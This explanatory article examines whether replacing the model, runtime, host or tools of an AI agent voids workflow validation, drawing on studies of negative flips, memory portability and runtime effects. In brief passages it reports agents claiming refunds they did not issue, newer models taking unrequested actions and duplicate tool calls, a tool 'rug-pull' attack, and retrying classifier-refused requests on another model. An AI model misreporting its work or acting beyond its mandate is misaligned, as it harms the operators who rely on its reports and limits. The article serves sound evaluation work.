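# Does replacing the model, runtime or tool vendor in an AI agent system require revalidating its workflows?

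## What is a validated agent workflow, and what counts as a substitution?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, carries out a task in several steps using tools such as databases and payment services. A workflow is one defined task that an agent carries out with given instructions, tools and limits. A company can test and approve a workflow before letting the agent handle real cases. The agent's parts keep changing after that, as developers retire models, hosting companies redirect requests from one model version to another, and operators switch suppliers to save money. Revalidation means producing the evidence for the approval again after such a change. People disagree about how much revalidation a given change requires.

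### How an agent works

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the runtime here and the "harness" or "scaffold" by many authors, does the rest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, give the runtime six functions. It turns raw results into observations the model can use, selects and formats the model's input, controls retries and stopping, converts the model's proposals into tool calls, stores memory, and enforces permissions and budgets. In their notation, step $t$ of a task runs

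$$c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t),$$

where $g$ is the goal, $o_{\le t}$ the observations so far, $\mu_t$ the runtime's memory, $c_t$ the input that the runtime builds, and $y_t$ the output that the model $M$ generates from it. The model has no other contact with the task. The runtime also decides what becomes of $y_t$, and one output may lead to several actions or to none.

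Suppose an online shop has a refund agent that handles 10,000 cases a month. The agent may refund up to $200 without a person's approval, which is its authority boundary. It may give the courier's tool, which books returns, only an order number and an address. This is a privacy constraint, a rule on which data the agent may use, store, send or disclose, and to whom. The agent must also resolve at least 90% of cases correctly. This is an acceptance criterion, a measurable condition the workflow must meet for approval.

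A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The runtime gives the model the message, the shop's refund policy and a description of each tool. The model returns a structured request to look up the order. The runtime queries the order database and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then proposes a $60 refund, and the runtime calls the payment tool. The runtime books the courier and sends a reply through the same loop. If the customer had claimed $350, the correct next step would have been to send a request to a supervisor.

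The refund policy is part of the agent's external state, meaning the instructions, persona, rules and memory that the operator keeps outside the model and loads into it. A $200 limit that exists only in this text is an instruction, which the model may fail to follow. The shop can also code the limit into the payment tool, which then rejects any larger refund that lacks approval. This code-enforced control holds whatever the model outputs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) also distinguishes persistent instructions, which are context that the model sees, from mandatory checks, which need a control outside the model's discretion.

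### Validation, benchmark scores and monitoring

Validation is documented evidence that a workflow meets its requirements in its intended use. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents in drug development, distinguishes validation from verification, which shows only that the developers built the system as intended. It also calls for evidence covering the agent's whole path, because a plausible final result can hide a bad step. In the shop, for example, a customer can get the right refund and be satisfied even though the agent sent their phone number to the courier.

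Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test for a refund agent much like this one. The agent has to call an identity check, issue a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The test then checks the stored records to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, because an agent can write that it has issued a refund when it has not. A language model grades the tone and clarity of the replies. A regression suite is a fixed set of such cases that the operator reruns after each change to find what has got worse.

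A benchmark score is weaker evidence than this, partly because it measures performance on somebody else's tasks. Burugupalli and colleagues accept generic benchmarks as a help in choosing a model, but they also ask for scenarios from the actual deployment, including boundary cases, missing data, conflicting evidence and foreseeable misuse. No public leaderboard covers what the shop's agent tells the shop's courier. The score also depends on the runtime the testers used, so it is a poor guide to what the model will do in a different one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% under a standardized runtime and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code.

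Monitoring means observing the workflow in live use, after approval. It covers cases that no tester thought of, and it can reveal a change that nobody announced. But it detects errors only after they happen. If a new model overpaid in 1% of cases, the shop would make 100 overpayments a month and find each one only after the money had left.

### The configuration behind the evidence

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, write an agent as a triple $(M, \Sigma, P)$: a model, the external state, and an interaction protocol that covers the task specification and the prompt format. That suits a study in which only the model changes. A deployed workflow has more replaceable parts, and a fuller description of it is

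$$C = (M, \Sigma, R, H, T),$$

with $R$ for the runtime, $H$ for the hosting provider and $T$ for the tools. The hosting provider is the company whose servers run the model, which need not be the company that trained it. A substitution replaces $M$, $R$, $H$ or a member of $T$ while the workflow is meant to stay the same. The external state is in the tuple because the test results depend on it, but an operator who rewrites the refund policy is changing the workflow itself.

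| Component | In the refund agent | A possible substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Model ($M$) | One version of a language model | The next version, or another developer's model |
| External state ($\Sigma$) | Refund policy, persona, notes on past cases | None: it stays fixed |
| Runtime ($R$) | Software that builds the input, runs tool calls and asks for approvals | A different agent framework |
| Hosting provider ($H$) | The cloud service that runs the model | The same model on another cloud |
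| Tools ($T$) | Order database, payment tool, courier's tool | A new courier with a different booking interface |

The borders between these parts are partly a convention. Gertler and colleagues divide the layer around the model into eight components. They separate the permission model from the sandbox, the technical barrier that limits what the agent's code can reach, because either can fail while the other still works. They also note that developers train some models together with particular runtimes, which makes the border between $M$ and $R$ less clear.

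A test result applies to the whole tuple. When the shop finds that its agent resolved 93% of the test cases, it has measured $C$. Once it swaps the model, it is running $C' = (M', \Sigma, R, H, T)$, which it has not measured. To carry the old result over, the shop needs an argument that the swapped part makes no difference to the requirement at issue. Sometimes it has such an argument. For example, if the payment tool rejects every unapproved refund above $200, $T$ enforces that limit on any single payment, so the limit still holds with a new model. The shop has no comparable argument for the 93%. More generally, Burugupalli and colleagues hold that evidence from elsewhere carries forward only where the configuration, data environment, tool permissions, workflow boundary and acceptance criteria are sufficiently aligned with those of the system under validation.

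Operators therefore need to record which $C$ the tests ran on, or they cannot tell later whether they still have that $C$. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends reporting the model version, runtime, tool privileges, retry and timeout policy, and execution environment with any benchmark score. The same list suits a validation file. Gertler and colleagues would add a record of the configuration in force at the start of each run, because deployment settings can differ from what the vendor shipped.

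### How substitutions arise

Some substitutions are upgrades that the operator chooses, for lower cost or better performance. The operator sets the date, can run the old and new versions side by side, and can decide against the change.

Customers lose that last option when the vendor retires the model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, along with any versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data). It gave six months' notice, its minimum for generally available models; preview models may get only about two weeks. Vendors retire other components too. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for Agent Builder, a product for building agent workflows, and for the stored prompts where some customers kept their instructions. Google released a new version of its hosted Antigravity agent on September 17, 2026 and scheduled the old one to shut down 18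 days later. The new version had different built-in tools for reading and editing files, so customers who ran those tools on their own machines had to adapt their code.

Hosting providers set their own schedules for retiring models. Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* allows 30 or 90 days between deprecation and retirement. The company stopped offering pay-per-token access to Kimi K2.7, an open model, on October 30, 2026. An operator who relied on that access can change the model or look for another host, and either change is a substitution.

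Automatic routing replaces a component without any action by the operator. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after making the older model generally available. Databricks also redirects some calls when a model's developer retires it at short notice, if the replacement costs the same and is backwards compatible. Backwards compatibility keeps the software running, but it doesn't guarantee that the new model resolves 90% of refund cases.

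Failover is routing that depends on the individual request. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* mentions a setting that lets an operator retry a request on another Claude model after a safety classifier refuses it. For the later Fable 5.1, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as valid fallbacks for retries at a reduced rate. With failover switched on, two models may handle successive steps of the same refund case, so validating only the main model leaves the other path untested.

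In a silent change, a component keeps its name but its behaviour shifts. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an August 2025 incident in which errors at Anthropic degraded Claude Sonnet 4 without changing its interface. One of the errors was a routing fault that affected up to 16% of requests. Tools can also change silently. Gertler and colleagues describe the "rug-pull" attack, in which a tool changes after the operator has vetted it but remains trusted.

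### Fixed identifiers and moving aliases

An operator's main defence against unplanned model changes is version pinning, which means naming an exact version in each request. A moving alias is a name that the provider always points to the newest version. Google switched its alias "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on January 21, 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, so an operator who used it got two new models in four months without changing any code.

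The form of a model name does not show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version whose weights and configuration Anthropic does not update.

Pinning has limits even where a provider honours it. Anthropic's guarantee covers the model, but the company may still change the servers around it, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities. It acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A pin therefore fixes $M$ but leaves part of $H$ free. Google promises less, stating that its stable models "usually don't change". A pin also expires when the model does. Google tells its cloud customers how to fix the errors that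 appear once a model reaches its retirement date, but customers who had specified Gemini 3.7 Flash by its exact name got a different model instead. For a validated workflow, an error is safer because it stops the agent and somebody notices.

### Three claims, and two answers

The shop's approval rests on three separate claims: that the agent stays within its authority, that it keeps the customer's data within the permitted limits, and that it resolves enough cases correctly. The last, the acceptance claim, is statistical, and its 90% criterion tolerates up to 1,000 wrongly resolved cases a month. The other two tolerate no failures, so a single unapproved refund of $350 breaches the authority boundary. A new model might raise the resolution rate to 95% but also start putting phone numbers in the courier's delivery notes, and the resolution rate would reflect only the improvement. Kang and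 colleagues similarly separate the claims that a model performs well and that the external state improves its performance from the claim that behaviour survives the replacement. The first two can be true when the third is false.

The strong view of revalidation is that every substitution voids a workflow's validation, so the operator has to produce all the evidence again. The weak view is that only some substitutions do this, and that others leave part or all of the evidence valid.

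Kang and colleagues come close to the strong form for models. They advise operators to treat every model replacement as a behavioural change that needs testing, and to test what the agent does because what it says it will do is a poor guide. In one of their three model pairs, the difference stayed within replication variance, which is the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged system. They learned this by running the tests, so it does little to support the weak form. Burugupalli and colleagues take the weaker line and tie revalidation to "material" changes in models, prompts, tools, orchestration, permissions or intended use, so their rule depends heavily on what counts as material. Gertler and colleagues define a change as material if it alters the model or the configuration of any of their eight components, but they use this definition to decide what an operator should record.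 Using it as a trigger for retesting would turn the weak form into the strong one.

The strong form, taken literally, is also hard to apply. The hosting provider is part of the tuple, so an unannounced update to a request router would void the shop's validation, and the shop could not tell when this had happened. The weak form avoids this problem, but it requires the operator to decide which changes are harmless, and for which of the three claims, before testing them.

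## How does behaviour change when only the model is replaced?

In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Of that group, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who needed more than a month, and only 13% described the swap as almost effortless. The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55% of them. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

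These percentages may come from a small number of companies. In the August wave of VentureBeat's surveys, 162 companies named a primary agent platform, according to Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026). If the October wave was about that size, about 75 respondents had swapped a model, and the 45% has a margin of error of about 11 points. VentureBeat also didn't ask what the companies had to rework. The developers' own migration guides give a better idea of that.

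### Why the same instructions produce different behaviour

Operators tend to write prompts by trial and error, adding lines until the model stops making mistakes. The finished prompt makes up for that model's weaknesses, which the next model may not share. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that older prompts often over-specify the process because earlier models needed more help, and that with GPT-5.5 the extra detail can add noise or make answers mechanical. For the next generation, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in a sample of internal tests on coding agents, leaner standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the amount of text processed by 41–66%. An operator who follows this advice therefore changes $\Sigma$ as well as $M$.

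Two models can also respond differently to the same sentence. Claude Fable 5.1 tends to comply when told to "answer directly without deliberating". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that, in the company's tests, the same kind of instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning first when its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering, was medium or higher. The reasoning counts towards the request's output limit, so a request with a tight limit can end before the model has written any answer. OpenAI cautions that repeating phrases like "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected steps. Suppose the online shop had put its supervisor rule in the prompt three times because an older model kept missing it. With the same prompt, GPT-5.6 might send $60 refunds to a supervisor. The agent would stay within its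 authority but resolve fewer cases on its own.

Output format matters more in an agent than in a chatbot because software has to parse what the model writes. Chishti and colleagues, at the Norwegian university NTNU, gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, with three to five runs each. Functions for database queries and authentication stayed stable across versions, but structured output varied. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in an extra layer of metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and some models added explanations to replies that should have contained only code. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 filled in the requested JSON, a common data format, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty. The team worked by hand through Anthropic's web interface, so the results show what kinds of change occur but give little indication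 of how often. One database function passed every check with Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day. The team suspects an unannounced change by the provider, though with so few runs ordinary variation could explain it. Operators can protect themselves by having software check the format. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends a light prompt rewrite for workflows that need a strict output format but have no schema or parser to enforce it.

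Some changes come from defaults that the operator never set. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high. A request that omits the setting still succeeds after the switch, and Anthropic notes that only its cost, speed and results differ. Refusals can change too. GPT-5.6 came with classifiers that check its output for cyber and biological misuse during generation. They can block a request or pause it for several seconds, and OpenAI concedes that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

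Newer models may also do more without being asked. Anthropic saw Fable 5.2, at higher effort settings, start subagents (additional model instances with their own subtasks) to review its work. Fable 5.1 did not do this on the same tasks. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as proactive and persistent on long tasks and advises customers to specify which actions need confirmation.

An operator that replaces its model loses all of its fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights of the old model. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for its shopping agent during internal testing and later decided to fine-tune less. Ren Zhang of PayPal told Marshall that one reason is having to repeat the fine-tuning for every new model.

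### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Let $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ equal 1 when the respective version is correct on a case and 0 when it is wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the standard definition of the negative flip rate,

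$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[c_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}} = 1].$$

The change in average accuracy is the share of cases that the update fixed minus the share that it broke:

$$\Delta = \Pr[c_{\text{old}} = 0,\ c_{\text{new}} = 1] - \Pr[c_{\text{old}} = 1,\ c_{\text{new}} = 0].$$

If the shop's old model resolves 930 of 1,000 test cases and the new one resolves 950, the new model may have fixed 20 and broken none, or fixed 60 and broken 40. If it broke 40, then 4.3% of the cases the old model resolved now fail, and they could all be of one kind, such as refunds on gift cards.

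Researchers in image recognition and language processing were already studying negative flips by 2021. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the problem widely known for commercial models in 2023. They found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June of that year, according to Chishti and colleagues. The MUSCLE paper by Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) applied the concept to updates of large language models and proposed a training method to reduce negative flips. This method helps developers more than it helps their customers.

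A flip may be noise, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. To separate real changes from this noise, Xu and Wu (*What Aggregate Scores Miss*, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, 900 public benchmark questions 50 times each. They changed only the model's name in the requests. The questions included 500 on graduate-level knowledge from SuperGPQA, 100 on olympiad mathematics from Omni-MATH hard and 300 on following precise instructions from IFBench.

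Xu and Wu classify a question as reliably improved or regressed if it meets two conditions. The difference between the two sets of 50 answers must be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, corrected so that the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions in each comparison is at most 5%. The success rate must also change by at least 20 percentage points. A question is practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within 20 points of zero. The remaining questions are inconclusive. To check the rule, Xu and Wu pooled each question's 100 answers, split them at random between two imaginary versions and classified the questions again, repeating this 1,000 times. In every comparison, the rule flagged 0.0% of questions in at least 95% of these trials.

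| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
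| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both reliable gains and reliable losses. On IFBench, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average by 1.9 points, yet 25 of the 300 questions (8.3%) regressed. An operator who looked only at the average would have accepted six of the nine changes, even though between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. Comparing a single run per model is also a poor way to identify regressions. When Xu and Wu did this, they saw 175 changes from correct to incorrect across the nine comparisons, but only 87 were reliable regressions.

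The results also depend on the starting version. Going from GPT-5.5 to Sol made answers to 15% of the mathematics questions reliably worse, but going from GPT-5.4 straight to Sol did so for only 5%, because some gains and losses cancelled out over the two steps. An operator who skips a version therefore can't rely on another company's test of the upgrade from the skipped version.

IFBench has two official scoring methods. The loose one cleans up surface formatting before checking the answer, and the strict one does not. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, so almost all of the strict drop came from formatting. Out of 15,000 responses per model, format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while answers that were wrong in substance rose only from 4,528 to 4,534. Whether this upgrade is a regression depends on the software that receives the output.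 A runtime that rejects malformed tool calls would turn the extra format failures into failed cases, while one that repairs small deviations might show no loss.

These rates come from single-turn benchmark questions and do not carry over to an agent workflow, because the models called no tools, changed no records and did not have to decide when to stop. Xu and Wu also picked benchmarks on which the models' success rates could either rise or fall. On MMLU-Pro, which they rejected, only 2 of 30 sampled questions had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any of the three models. A workflow of mostly easy cases might have fewer flips per step, but it also has more steps that can go wrong.

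### The same upgrade in enterprise workflows

The comparison in Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (July 2026) is much closer to what an operator needs to know. Toloka, which runs its own benchmark of AI agents, tested GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra on 711 simulated enterprise tasks in six fields, including airlines, travel and logistics. In each task the agent had to inspect records, read a policy, call tools and leave a database in exactly the state experts had specified. Toloka ran every task five times per configuration and ignored the agent's own account of its work.

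| Effort setting | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

GPT-5.6 did worse in all four matched comparisons, although Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent benchmarks. Such a drop seems unusual. On the same 711 tasks, the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added 3.0 points, and all eleven other same-family upgrades that Toloka checked raised the score. An operator can therefore reasonably expect a newer version to do better on average, but would have been wrong about GPT-5.6.

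Toloka looked at every task that one model solved in at least four of five runs and the other in at most one. It counted 123 changes for the worse and 30 for the better. A Claude model reviewed the 123 twice and attributed 39 to 43 of them to unnecessary actions, such as creating a duplicate ticket or making further changes after the correct one. In another 30 or 31, the agent entered a wrong value in the right record, and in 23 to 28 it found the relevant rule but misapplied it. It failed to find information in only three or four. In one travel case, the agent worked out that the customer should get $662 back because a $35 fee was non-refundable, but then refunded the full $697.

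The online shop's controls would not stop this kind of error. If the new model refunded a $60 lamp plus a $9 delivery fee that the policy excludes, the payment tool would accept the $69 refund because it is under the $200 limit. The tool would also accept a duplicate refund unless someone had coded a check for one. Exact duplicate tool calls rose from 19% with GPT-5.5 to between 24% and 30% with the GPT-5.6 configurations.

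Scores fell by about four points from GPT-5.5 to Sol in Toloka's tests and on two of Xu and Wu's three benchmarks, but the causes differ. The problem on IFBench was almost entirely formatting. In Toloka's airline tasks, GPT-5.6 made far fewer malformed tool calls than GPT-5.5 but scored lower because of what it did with the calls that went through. A more tolerant parser, which the IFBench result might suggest, would have fixed little in the airline tasks.

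Sol at medium effort lost nothing on the hardest fifth of the tasks. The largest losses, of 7.9 and 5.4 points, came on moderately difficult tasks that other models usually solved, so a regression suite of only hard cases could have missed them. Raising effort from medium to extra-high added about 1,100 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per run for both new models but did not reliably improve results. Terra gained 2.5 points, while Sol's 0.2-point gain was indistinguishable from zero.

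The main weakness is that Toloka collected the GPT-5.5 runs in April and May and the GPT-5.6 runs in July. It acknowledges that it cannot rule out unseen changes on the provider's servers in between, so $H$ could account for some of the difference. The reviewers also raised at least one doubt about the grading of 71 of the 153 strong changes, mostly because the policy wording allowed another reading, although removing the five suspected grading errors moved no result by more than 0.2 points. Because Toloka held the policies, tools and settings fixed, its figures describe a drop-in replacement. Rewriting the instructions for GPT-5.6 might have recovered some of the loss.

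### Memory that the old model wrote

The new model inherits the notes that the shop's agent keeps on past cases. These notes are part of $\Sigma$, so formally they stay the same. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how useful such notes are to a different model. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, using random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, stored the histories in several formats, and each model answered questions from its own store and from the other's.

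With free-form notes, switching models had opposite effects in the two directions. Qwen answered 47.2% of the questions correctly from its own notes and 33.9% from Llama's, a loss of 13.3 points. Llama answered 37.6% correctly from its own notes and 47.5% from Qwen's, a gain of 9.9 points. One of the study's planned tests came out negative because there was no penalty for switching when averaged over both directions, but an operator switches in only one direction.

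When a new model works from the old model's notes, the loss of accuracy appears to come mostly from facts the old model left out, rather than from the new model misreading the notes. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the notes' accuracy shortfall to the writing stage, and a partial attempt to rewrite notes in the new reader's style recovered none of it. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 64.5%. Some of the apparent damage from an upgrade may therefore have existed before it, unnoticed because nobody had compared the notes with the original records.

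Replacing the model had much less effect when the memory was in a fixed format. When both models filled in the same predefined fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, accuracy changed by about a tenth of a point or less whichever model had written the records. The comparison somewhat favours this format, because Goyal and Ray designed the fields around the same kinds of event that the questions covered, and the models searched these records differently from the notes. But a refund case consists largely of an order number, an amount, a reason and a decision, so the shop could store most of its memory this way.

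Repairing bad notes requires the original history. Rewriting the notes without it never brought the new model to 90% of its performance with notes it wrote itself. When given the history, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76, but Llama never did because it hit its output limit before finishing. Keeping full customer histories for this purpose also reduces customers' privacy.

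Many agents search their memory with a second model, an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. Replacing the embedding model makes the old lists incompatible with new searches. Goyal and Ray upgraded one such model and gained 11.9 points of accuracy when they reprocessed all the stored texts, but only 5.0 when they reprocessed half. Both versions produced lists of the same length, so reprocessing only half the texts caused no error message.

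Something similar can happen when the model is replaced partway through a case. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that the runtime sends back with later requests, and no model outside the 5.2 generation can read them. If a failover moves a refund case to a model outside that generation, the interface drops the blocks and the request still succeeds, according to Anthropic. The second model receives the earlier messages and tool results but continues without the reasoning behind them.

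### Can an operator predict which cases will flip?

If negative flips could be predicted, an operator could retest only the cases likely to flip, or send those cases back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for a way to predict them in five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and in the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3. All the models were small and open, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

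On multiple-choice questions, flips tended to fall where the old model was less confident. Ranking MMLU-Pro questions by the old model's lack of confidence put a random flip above a random non-flip 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%. The new model's confidence predicted flips best for multiple choice. On harder mathematics and code, it often helped to measure how much the two versions differed in the probabilities they gave to the same text. No measure was best for every task or update. The programming results are uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips on HumanEval.

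The new model's confidence also became far less useful when Sheng and Lu stopped limiting the test to questions the old model had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the accuracy of ranking by confidence fell from at least 82% to at most 63%. An operator cannot apply that limit to live cases. Many of the other measures need access to a model's internal states or full output probabilities, which commercial providers generally do not share.

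Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some flips but loses correct answers that only the new model would have produced. Of the three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain (1.8 points), and they chose the measure after seeing the results. The method also requires access to the old model, so it stops working for a hosted model once the vendor retires the old version.

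## What changes when the runtime, the hosting provider or a tool is replaced?

Replacing something around the model can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that companies will probably see "the most severely different results based on the harness". Kus thinks the choice of leading model matters less, because they are all very good. Box now tests models and runtimes in pairs to find combinations that work. Controlled studies support testing in pairs but give less support to Kus's ranking. In these studies, changing the model usually affected results more than changing the runtime did, although most of the models tested differed more in ability than the leading ones do.

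### What the runtime decides

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) divide the runtime's work into three procedures: building the model's input, carrying out its actions and deciding when to stop. A new runtime can change all three while the model stays the same. To see how much individual parts matter, Wang and colleagues built a small runtime whose features they could switch off one at a time, and ran two open models in it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, on 107 medical tasks. The tasks closest to refund work are 24 browser tasks, such as resolving an insurance denial across a hospital's records and an insurer's website.

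Context assembly had the largest effect there. When summarizing of older steps was switched off, the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 attempts at the browser tasks, and Qwen's success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Wang and colleagues had set a low input limit so that summarizing would happen often. In five released runtimes with the models' normal limits, it happened in only 2–5% of attempts. The online shop might therefore see no difference between two runtimes on ordinary refunds, but find that one of them drops an important detail from a long dispute.

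Runtimes also differ in what they do when the model's own output gets too long. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding runtimes: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. With Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code reached its output limit in 52 attempts on the larger of two task sets and prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this, so 34 of its attempts ended with a truncated response, and 33 of those failed. On the affected tasks, a higher limit raised OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could explain the gain (p = 0.076).

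Tool calls can fail because the runtime requires a form that the model doesn't use. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models had to search for a tool and then call it through a general-purpose function. In 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations, Qwen found the tools but called them directly by name, and the runtime rejected the calls. Qwen recovered and matched its normal score, but used three times as many tokens. In Hermes, a released runtime, turning off a similar search feature raised Qwen's success rate on 12 browser tasks from 17% to 50%.

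Stopping rules and reminders affect whether the agent finishes. When Wang and colleagues removed the running plan that their runtime showed the model, GPT-OSS-120B's median number of turns on browser tasks fell from 176.5 to 63, and its success rate dropped from 18% to about zero. They also compared five released runtimes on calculation and retrieval tasks, where the main difference was how often the agent delivered an answer, which varied by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that every runtime answered, scores mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points. A refund workflow moved to a runtime that finishes less often would have more abandoned cases, and a test that scored only completed cases would miss them.

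Retries and default permissions matter more for an agent that moves money, though none of these experiments isolated them. If the shop's old runtime stops when a payment call times out but the new one retries it automatically, the customer may be paid twice when the first payment went through and only the confirmation was lost. The runtime can repeat the call without involving the model, so the model's context may contain no record of the retry. Permissions can also be lost in the switch. If the supervisor's approval was a setting in the old runtime, the new runtime's defaults apply until somebody recreates it.

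### One model in several runtimes

Marshall's example, a 63.3% pass rate for Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3, matches a result in Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*. Runta, which sells infrastructure for running agents, gave Kimi K3 the same 30 software tasks in 12 configurations of nine runtimes. Pass rates ranged from 50.0% with OpenCode and Hermes to 66.7% with OpenAI's Codex, a difference of five tasks. With only 30 tasks, each pass rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

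The differences in cost are harder to dismiss. Claude Code and one configuration of DeepSeek's runtime both passed 63.3% of the tasks, but Runta lists a median cost per task of $18.34 for Claude Code and $3.28 for DeepSeek's runtime. The medians for successful tasks alone were $0.29 and $0.12, so failed attempts probably explain most of the difference.

The ranking of runtimes for Kimi K3 also changed with the set of tasks. Composio's *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026* tested the model on 25 tasks in business applications. Codex, the best runtime in Runta's test, had the lowest pass rate in Composio's, at 68%, compared with 88% for the best. All eight runtimes passed 12 of the tasks and all failed three, so the differences come from the other ten. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven runtimes with ten models and also found no runtime that was best for every model. The share of tasks that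 GLM-5.3 completed in full varied by 13.5 percentage points between runtimes.

Such differences mean little without knowing how much results vary when nothing changes. Liu and Han measured this by rerunning the same model in the same runtime. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Replacing the runtime also changed 13%, while replacing the model changed 26%. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

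A single run can easily mislead. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, no two runtimes differed by more than 0.2 points. In a repeat run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

There were real exceptions, but whether a runtime did better or worse depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two runtimes with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. An operator therefore can't rely on a runtime comparison that used a different model. Results also depend partly on how well the adapter connects the runtime to the task. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same runtime scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

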